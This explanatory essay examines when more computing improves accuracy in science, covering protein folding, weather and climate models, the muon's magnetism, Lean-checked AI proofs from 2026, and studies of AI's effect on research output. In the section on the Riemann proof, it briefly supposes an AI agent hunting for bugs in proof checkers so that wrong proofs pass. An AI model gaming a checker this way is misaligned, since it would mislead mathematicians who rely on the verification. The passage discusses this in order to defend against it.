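The largest jump in protein prediction came from AlphaFold. At the 2018 contest, the first version's median score on the hardest proteins was just under 60. AlphaFold 2 raised that to 87 in 2020, and its median across all proteins was 92. Thompson says in the MIT interview that growth in computing predicts these improvements well. The computing used by the programs in his data rose about 29,000-fold between 2015 and 2021. But at Rosetta@home's rate of improvement, that increase would have added only one to four points.

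AlphaFold 2 needed modern computing power, but that would not have been enough without a better method and a great deal of data. It is a neural network that learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which experimenters had worked out over half a century. It also compares each protein with related ones in other species, because parts that touch each other tend to change together as species evolve. Training the final version took John Jumper and colleagues about 11 days on 128 processor cores designed for AI, and would have been impossible on the computers of the 1990s. The trained network can predict the structure of a typical protein in minutes.

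Weather forecasting has since changed in a similar way. Traditional forecasts simulate the movement of air, heat and water by solving equations. A *learned* weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. It predicts the next few hours from current conditions, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a learned model called GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 AI processors. In 2023 they reported that it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading traditional system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

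Forecasters now use such models every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system on 25 February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, with about a thousandfold less energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025). In July 2025 it added a learned *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes.

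The results since then mostly favour the learned models. In ECMWF's comparison of five-day forecasts (Haiden, 2026), the learned ensemble typically made 10% to 20% fewer large temperature errors outside the tropics between December and February, though it was not always better in Europe. In May 2026 ECMWF released a new version of its single-forecast model that also beat the physics-based system on waves and snow cover.

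The physics-based system has improved too. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its ensemble's errors for temperature and wind near the ground fell by 10%, although rain forecasts improved by at most 1%. Haiden credits a late 2024 upgrade to method and data, which changed how the system represents its own uncertainty and made more use of temperature readings over land.

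So the most accurate forecast is no longer always the one that takes the most computing to run. But the thousandfold saving applies only to running the forecast, and learned models still depend on simulations that take a lot of computing. They are trained mostly on reconstructions of past weather, which ECMWF made by combining old observations with its physics-based model. AIFS also starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that the physics-based system produced.

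### How much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles

Climate scientists simulate the same atmosphere with much the same equations, but for a long time faster computers did little to narrow the range for their most important number, *climate sensitivity*, which is the long-term warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A 1979 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013. NOAA's computing power grew roughly a millionfold over those 34 years.

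A simple formula shows why the number is so hard to pin down. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth then warms until it sends the same amount of extra energy back into space. If it sends out λ more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the final warming is

*S* = 4/λ

The warming is 3.1°C if λ is 1.3, 4.4°C if λ is 0.9, and 2.4°C if λ is 1.7. An error of 0.4 watts per square metre, in either direction, in how the planet responds to a degree of warming therefore covers most of the 1979 range.

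Clouds can easily cause an error of that size, because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. Many clouds are a few hundred metres across, while the cells in a typical global climate model are tens of kilometres wide or more. Programmers therefore add approximate rules for the clouds inside each cell, and different groups choose different rules. Making the cells a thousand times narrower would take about a trillion times the computing. Smaller improvements reduce other errors but leave most of these rules in place, so they don't necessarily bring the models' results closer together. *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* notes that the latest generation of models gave a wider range of sensitivities than the one before, with a higher upper end.

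Scientists also can't score a model's climate sensitivity as they score a weather forecast. They can check today's simulated clouds against satellite measurements, but Loeb, Su and Kato (2016) explain in *Understanding Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity Using Observations of Earth's Energy Budget* that short records provide little information about long-term warming. The planet's response depends on which regions warm, and natural variation over a few years produces a different pattern from a century of greenhouse warming.

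*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the range by combining the warming since the nineteenth century, studies of individual processes such as cloud formation, and evidence of much older climates, including the last ice age. A sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. The cooling during the ice age was the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C. The combined evidence gave a range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, with a 66% chance of containing the true value. Under different assumptions, the range was as wide as 2.3 to 4.5°C.

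As with drug tests, combining evidence helps most when the sources have different errors. Sherwood and colleagues therefore avoided taking the strength of key feedbacks directly from climate models unless they could check it against other evidence. They still used the models to work out what observations each possible sensitivity would produce. The simulations showed, for example, that the climate could have warmed fairly little in the twentieth century even if sensitivity was high. Computing thus made old data more informative, but they warn that an error in the models could still affect all three kinds of evidence.

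A narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate, and nobody will be able to score this range against the outcome for a long time. Later research has already suggested changes. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2024) lowered the estimate after accounting for where the ice-age cooling took place. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of ice in clouds and also argued against very high values.

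### The muon's magnetism

In particle physics, a large simulation changed an accepted answer. The muon, a short-lived particle like the electron but 207 times as heavy, behaves like a tiny magnet. A number called *g* describes its magnetism, and in the simplest quantum theory *g* is exactly 2. Other particles, which appear and vanish around the muon, make *g* slightly larger. Undiscovered particles would change it too, so physicists compare the measured value with the one they calculate from the known particles.

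For about twenty years the calculation and the measurement disagreed. In 2021 the gap reached 4.2 standard deviations, short of the five at which physicists usually claim a discovery. Most of the uncertainty in the calculation came from the strong force, which holds quarks together. The equations for this force are known but extremely hard to solve, so physicists estimated its contribution from experiments that collided electrons with their antiparticles, positrons.

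The alternative was to solve the equations on a *lattice*, a grid of points in space and time. Early lattice results were too imprecise to settle anything. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) describes how their collaboration improved them. In 2017 the largest error came from simulating too small a box, about 6 femtometres wide (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre). In 2020 they added simulations of an 11-femtometre box and used better algorithms, which made the result 3.4 times as precise. To their surprise, it was close to the experimental value and well above the estimate from collisions.

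Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues then reduced the smallest grid spacing from 0.064 to 0.048 femtometres in *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g−2 to 0.48%* (2026). The main error from the grid is proportional to the square of the spacing, so it fell by almost half. Simulating this finer grid alone took nearly as much computing as the whole 2020 calculation.

Physicists know how this error shrinks, so they can also estimate the answer for an infinitely fine grid. Suppose a simulation gives 102 with a spacing of 2 and 100.5 with a spacing of 1. If the error is *k* times the square of the spacing, the first result is too high by 4*k* and the second by *k*. The difference of 1.5 is 3*k*, so *k* is 0.5 and the true answer is 100. The collaboration used seven spacings and several versions of the formula, and included the disagreement between versions in its uncertainty.

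To avoid steering the answer, the researchers also multiplied their data by secret random numbers, which they removed only after finishing the analysis. Other groups then got similar results with their own programs. This agreement matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* points out, details of a program or the machine it runs on can sometimes change a simulation's results.

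In 2025 an international group of theorists replaced the collision-based estimate with an average of lattice results. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), this raised the estimate of the strong force's main contribution from 6,931 ± 40 to 7,132 ± 61, in units of 10⁻¹¹. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between experiment and theory at 38 ± 63 in the same units, so the two agree within the uncertainty. With the old estimate, the gap would have been about 5.5 standard deviations, enough for many physicists to claim a discovery.

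The new uncertainty is larger than the old one, but not by enough to explain why the conflict disappeared. Even with the old uncertainty, a gap of 38 would be less than one standard deviation. Boccaletti and colleagues' result is more precise than either estimate, and their prediction is half a standard deviation from the measurement.

Nobody has yet explained what went wrong with the collision estimate. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) note that a newer collision experiment, CMD-3, disagrees with an older one, KLOE, by more than five standard deviations. The lattice results are much closer to CMD-3. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for a smaller part of the strong force's effect, where their lattice result differs by 4.6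 standard deviations from estimates that leave out CMD-3. Hertzog and Hoferichter expect physicists to use collision data again once they understand the disagreement. The theory also needs to become about four times as precise to match the experiment, so the current comparison could still miss a small effect from undiscovered particles.

### Conditions under which computing raises accuracy

These cases differ in whether researchers know the equations, whether errors shrink as the calculation gets finer, and how often they can compare predictions with outcomes:

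| Case | Are the equations known? | Does a finer or longer calculation reduce the error? | How often do outcomes arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, the rules are exact | Yes, by looking further ahead | Every game |
| Weather | Yes for air, only roughly for clouds | Yes, with diminishing returns | Every day |
| Muon | Yes | Yes, at a known rate | Rarely |
| Protein structure | Yes, but too hard to solve directly | Very little with older methods | About 170,000 known structures, and a contest every two years |
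| Climate sensitivity | Only roughly for clouds | Not reliably | Not yet |

A field doesn't need all three. The muon researchers had only one measured value to compare with, but they knew the equations and could measure how their errors shrank. AlphaFold's developers didn't solve the equations for a folding protein, but they had a huge number of correct answers to learn from. Weather forecasters have both advantages, which may be why their forecasts have improved with both simulations and learned models. Researchers who estimate climate sensitivity or predict whether a new drug will work in patients have neither advantage to the same degree.

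The conditions also apply to particular questions within a science. Climate models share many of their equations with weather models, and researchers can check some of their predictions, such as the pattern of warming so far. But researchers can neither simulate in detail nor observe the clouds of a much warmer world. A claim that computing will improve "climate science" or "biology" is therefore too broad to judge until someone names the quantity to be predicted.

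Even when the equations are known, researchers have to decide how to use their computing power. A more detailed climate model takes longer to run, so they can run it fewer times and learn less about how its results depend on uncertain assumptions. A group that always chooses more detail may end up with one detailed simulation and little idea of how wrong it is.

### Whether cheap computing tempts scientists to choose models by error alone

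Learned weather models make forecasts more accurate without giving anyone a simpler explanation of the weather. The philosopher Paul Humphreys discussed this kind of trade-off in *Extending Ourselves*, a book about computing in science. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought computers let scientists use less simplified models but can make the process "epistemically opaque". This happens when a computation is too fast for people to follow, or when no explicit procedure links the inputs to the outputs. He also held that a simple mechanism helps people understand something only if there is good reason to think the mechanism is real.

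Formánek examines a worrying scenario suggested by Humphreys and others, in which scientists use growing computing power to tune their models and choose between them only by how much they reduce error. He replies that reducing error has never been the only goal of science and that scientists have always had other reasons for preferring a model. He also concludes that modern computing largely doesn't make choosing by error alone more attractive.

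Weather forecasting offers some support for both sides. A model that predicts storms better is more useful to someone deciding whether to evacuate a town, even if nobody can explain how it works. Forecasts can be checked against new weather every day, so the errors of a model that had merely memorised the past would soon show.

Whether a better score means a better forecast depends on which error the model minimises. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal odds. If a storm counts as 1 and no storm as 0, a forecaster who names one town has a total squared error of 0 when right and 2 when wrong, which averages 1. A forecaster who predicts half a storm in each town always has a total squared error of 0.5. That is a better score for a forecast of weather that can't happen. Early learned models had this problem and produced blurred forecasts. ECMWF trains its learned ensemble on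 a score that rewards a realistic range of outcomes instead.

Knowledge of physics can also reduce error directly. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes limits added to the model to keep its outputs physically consistent. Physical consistency is a reason to prefer a model apart from its accuracy, but these limits also substantially improved the model's rain forecasts.

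Choosing a model by its error on past data is much riskier when the outcomes that matter haven't happened yet. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl compared climate models that reproduced twentieth-century warming fairly well, but their climate sensitivities differed by a factor of two or more. The more sensitive models tended to assume that air pollution had cooled the planet more, which cancelled the extra warming. The models had similar errors on past temperatures but would give very different forecasts for a century with more carbon dioxide and cleaner air.

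## Using computers to check proofs in mathematics

If someone writes out a proof in enough detail, a computer can check every step, so mathematicians don't have to wait for an outcome to learn whether an answer is right. A program can then make thousands of bad attempts at a problem without misleading anyone, as long as the checker rejects them all.

### What a checker does to many attempts

Suppose an AI model makes *N* independent attempts at a problem, and each is right with probability *p*. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one is right is

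1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance within 500. If the checker never errs, every answer it accepts is right, even though 99% of the model's attempts are wrong. Running more attempts then solves more problems without making the accepted answers less accurate.

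Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is the earlier PPV formula with a power of 100%. Extra attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make what it accepts more likely to be right, because *N* doesn't appear in the formula.

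| Attempts that are right (*p*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, where *p* is small.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied repeated attempts at programming tasks, where the checker is usually a set of tests that run the code on sample inputs. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed the tests, and even with unlimited attempts they couldn't match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. People had hoped they could, because earlier research found that the share of tasks with at least one correct solution keeps growing as a model makes more attempts. When a wrong answer did more harm than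 no answer, the best number of attempts was sometimes below ten.

AI models that judge proofs written in ordinary language have the same weakness. Better models can lower *f*, but even GPT-5 missed far too many wrong steps in Pandit and colleagues' olympiad proofs to be a safe checker for a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts.

### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

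Lean treats each statement as a *type*, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean works out the object's type from the types of its parts and compares the result with the statement. Lean rejects the proof if any part doesn't fit.

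A small program called the *kernel* makes this final check. The result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician, a search program or an AI model found the proof, or on how many attempts failed first. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to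 prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

Lean code can also be correct but prove less than the paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only an intermediate result.

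A formal proof may differ from the written proof even when both state the same theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal check still supports the theorem, but it gives readers little reason to trust the written argument.

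### From the four-colour theorem to the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians used computers in proofs long before they could check the results with proof assistants. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer examine them, which took more than a thousand hours. Many mathematicians were uneasy, because nobody could repeat the work by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof with the proof assistant Coq, so readers no longer had to trust programs written for that one problem.

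The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Hales announced a proof that combined about 300 pages of argument with extensive computer calculation. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right, but they couldn't check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to produce a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. The formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

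Proof assistants checked proofs reliably, but hardly anyone could spend 20 work-years on one theorem. They reject even a correct argument if it skips steps, as nearly all mathematical proofs do. AI models have now greatly reduced the work of translating proofs into a form that proof assistants accept. In September 2026 an Anthropic model turned a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Buzzard, who had been working on his own formal proof, wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise. He ran out of memory when he tried to check the code, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

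Mathematicians can also use the method on their own work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

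### How people checked the AI results of 2026

AI models solved several famous problems in 2026, and people checked the answers in different ways. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

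The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much easier to check. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one point into another by applying polynomials to its coordinates. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that the conjecture's main condition makes a map reversible close to any given point. The conjecture said that such a map must be reversible everywhere. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. Checking it means multiplying out one formula, the determinant, to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and then confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the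 counterexample in another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

The *fast Fourier transform* is the standard way to split a signal into its frequencies, and it takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. In November OpenAI proved that about *n*√(log *n*) steps are enough, and that no method can use substantially fewer in the standard model of such calculations. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and √(log *n*) is about 4.5. These formulas leave out constant factors, which could make the new method slower in practice. Trial runs can test how fast an algorithm is, but they can't show that every other algorithm is slower. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that OpenAI's result has a Lean proof.

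On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space keeps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace within itself, as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. The paper gives an operator that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

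The Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value, needed the most checking. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. Suppose one such claim in 10,000 is right, and a referee wrongly accepts one bad proof in 100. An accepted proof then has about a 1% chance of being right.

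Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, about seven times the size of Mathlib, with no readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which they used so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

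Using several checkers addresses the reasonable worry that the kernel may have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. These bugs matter because the formula treats *f* as fixed, but an AI agent that searched for bugs could find wrong proofs that pass far more often than random errors would. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

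A second checker helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two checkers each accept one wrong proof in a million, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a trillion. But two checkers for the proof assistant Lean could still share a flaw if Lean's underlying logic were faulty. Breitner therefore wrote a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that it can't accept a false result.

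AI models can also help find errors in proofs that nobody has formalised. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. As Torres recounts, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the proof.

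### Extra attempts or better models

A reliable checker makes failed attempts harmless, but the number of attempts alone is unlikely to explain these results. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It would get the whole proof right with probability 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed in 37% of its attempts. At 50% per step, it would need about 10<sup>30</sup> attempts, which no computer could make.

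If a checker tests each step as the model writes it, the 90% model can retry just the steps that fail, and would need only about 111 tries in total. Lean can test whether a step is valid, but not whether it leads towards the theorem, and most valid steps don't. A person or a model has to choose which valid steps to follow, so the model's judgement still matters.

The Jacobian counterexample is good evidence for this. Tao observed that it is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians had fast computers and had been able to check such examples for decades, but they lacked a good way to decide where to look.

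Some of that judgement came from people. According to a comparison by Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, which Torres cites, Alpöge guided Claude through months of work on the Riemann hypothesis, while most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. Developers also used computing to train the models, run them for longer and check the proofs, all of which contributed to the results. A cleaner test would give an older model the same problems and the same amount of computing.

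### Whether a correct proof is enough

Few people now doubt that the checked theorems are true, but some dispute whether truth should be the goal of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also object that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

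The medallists' argument resembles Scannell's about drug tests. For centuries, a solution to a famous problem reliably indicated new insight, because a person could hardly find one without developing new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If an AI model can produce the solution without anyone gaining the insight, solving a famous problem has lost much of its predictive validity as a test of insight. The medallists fear that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

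People can also gain understanding without solving anything. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he noticed a pattern. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to the constant *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

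In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies to the medallists. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He thinks machine proofs add to what mathematicians can build on and may force people to decide what is worth understanding.

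M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees about understanding, but points out that universities have rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for doing efficiently what institutions chose to reward. He also questions why anyone should assume AI's abilities will stop at proving theorems.

Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* has an error of less than √*x* log *x* / 8π for any *x* above about 2,700. For *x* = 10<sup>100</sup>, that bound makes the formula accurate to about 46 digits. Mathematicians can now rely on the bound without reading the 17 million lines. But they can't take a method from a proof they don't understand and apply it to another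 problem, and reusing methods in this way is a large part of what the medallists want to protect.

People can sometimes recover the understanding afterwards. Tao posted his "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample within about a day of the announcement. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen) later showed that a few simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the counterexample, but could not explain their coefficients, even though the formula is short enough to fit in a social media post. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last. He expects digesting that proof to take some time, though mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge for help.

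## Judging AI-produced research where checking is slow

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. If an AI model helps write a paper about a protein or a minimum wage, a reviewer needs hours to judge it, and another team may need months to repeat the work, which few papers ever receive. People who want to know how AI has affected these fields therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how much scientists publish, which topics they choose and how experts rate AI's ideas.

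### How many more papers AI users write

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. After scientists started writing with a language model, they posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science). The increase ranged from 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably save the most time when a model writes their English.

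Hardly any authors disclose that they used AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a disclosure rate of 1.5% for medical manuscripts. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore had to detect AI use from the wording of abstracts. They counted how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts, and counted again. They flagged a later abstract if its wording was close enough to that of the rewrites, and dated each author's adoption of AI to the month of their first flagged abstract. This method misses authors who used AI only for ideas, code or analysis, or who heavily edited the text it produced. It also can't show which co-author used the model.

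The rule for dating adoption caused a more serious problem. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that it can produce an apparent gain where none exists. Suppose a useless detector flags each paper at random with probability *p*. The month before an author's first flag has no flagged papers, so it tends to be a month in which the author posted fewer papers than usual. If an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the expected output in that month is μ(1 − *p*). Later months return to μ, so output seems to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.3, that is a 43% increase, even though the author's average output hasn't changed.

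Renault and colleagues then repeated the original analysis on arXiv papers and got a gain of about 43%. When they flagged abstracts that contained an ordinary word, such as "data" or "paper", the gain was about 45%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the problem is real but too small to explain their result. Their detector flags only about 15% of papers, which by the formula above would create a false gain of about 17%. They also used two methods that avoid the problem. In the first, authors whom the detector flagged in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in early 2024 than in early 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. The second compared adopters with authors who had not yet adopted AI, or never did, and found a 7% gain, which they consider a lower bound.

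So AI users probably post more papers, but the increase is likely smaller than first estimated. None of these methods shows that AI caused the increase. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found more signs of AI in papers by authors who often post preprints. Authors who were about to become more productive anyway may also have tried AI sooner.

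### Whether good writing still indicates good research

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing, traditionally a sign of quality, went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

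Their explanation is that complex, precise prose used to take effort, so authors who managed it had often been careful with the research too. A model can now give a weak paper the same polish. Another possible explanation is that reviewers recognise AI writing and mark it down regardless of how good the research is. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that a manuscript's perceived quality falls by 0.32 points on a five-point scale when readers learn that AI helped to write it. Under either explanation, editors can no longer rely on writing quality to sort submissions quickly.

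### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, trained a language model to identify which papers use AI methods, based on their titles and abstracts. They applied it to 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences since 1980, and it identified 310,957 (0.75%) as using AI. Most of these used older kinds of machine learning, so the results are only weak evidence about chatbots.

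Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These gaps remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. A well-funded laboratory, for example, may find it easier both to adopt AI and to publish.

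The study measured breadth by using another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less than usual, which suggests that their authors were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

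The 4.63% is the difference in topic coverage between AI papers and other papers. It doesn't mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics, since AI papers were less than 1% of the total. Hao and colleagues found that AI research is concentrated in areas with plentiful data. That is sensible, since AI needs data, but it becomes harmful if it draws scientists away from questions with little data, such as how life began.

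Evidence is mixed on whether language models widen or narrow research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted them cited more books, more recent papers and slightly less famous ones, so each author drew on a wider range of sources. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) gave AI agents a set of papers and asked for new ideas. The ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the frontier of research the following year, compared with 36.5% for human papers that cited the same starting papers. That measure favours people, though, because human authors largely determine the following year's keywords.

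### What scientists thought of AI hypotheses about their own work

The largest test of AI's ideas is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They took 121,640 preprints, extracted the question each one addressed, and removed text that gave away its authors' hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses. More than 5,000 of the preprints' authors each rated five AI hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true, and whether they would want to pursue them.

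Every model was less likely than the human authors to propose that an expected effect doesn't exist. The human authors proposed this in only about 0.8% of papers, and in 90.6% of those papers, none of the models did. The difference affects few papers, but some of them may stop a field from pursuing a mistaken idea.

The models included 19 ordinary chat models and seven newer reasoning models, which, like GPT-5, think at length before they answer. The chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses. The reasoning models proposed hypotheses as varied as the human ones, but they still avoided negative hypotheses.

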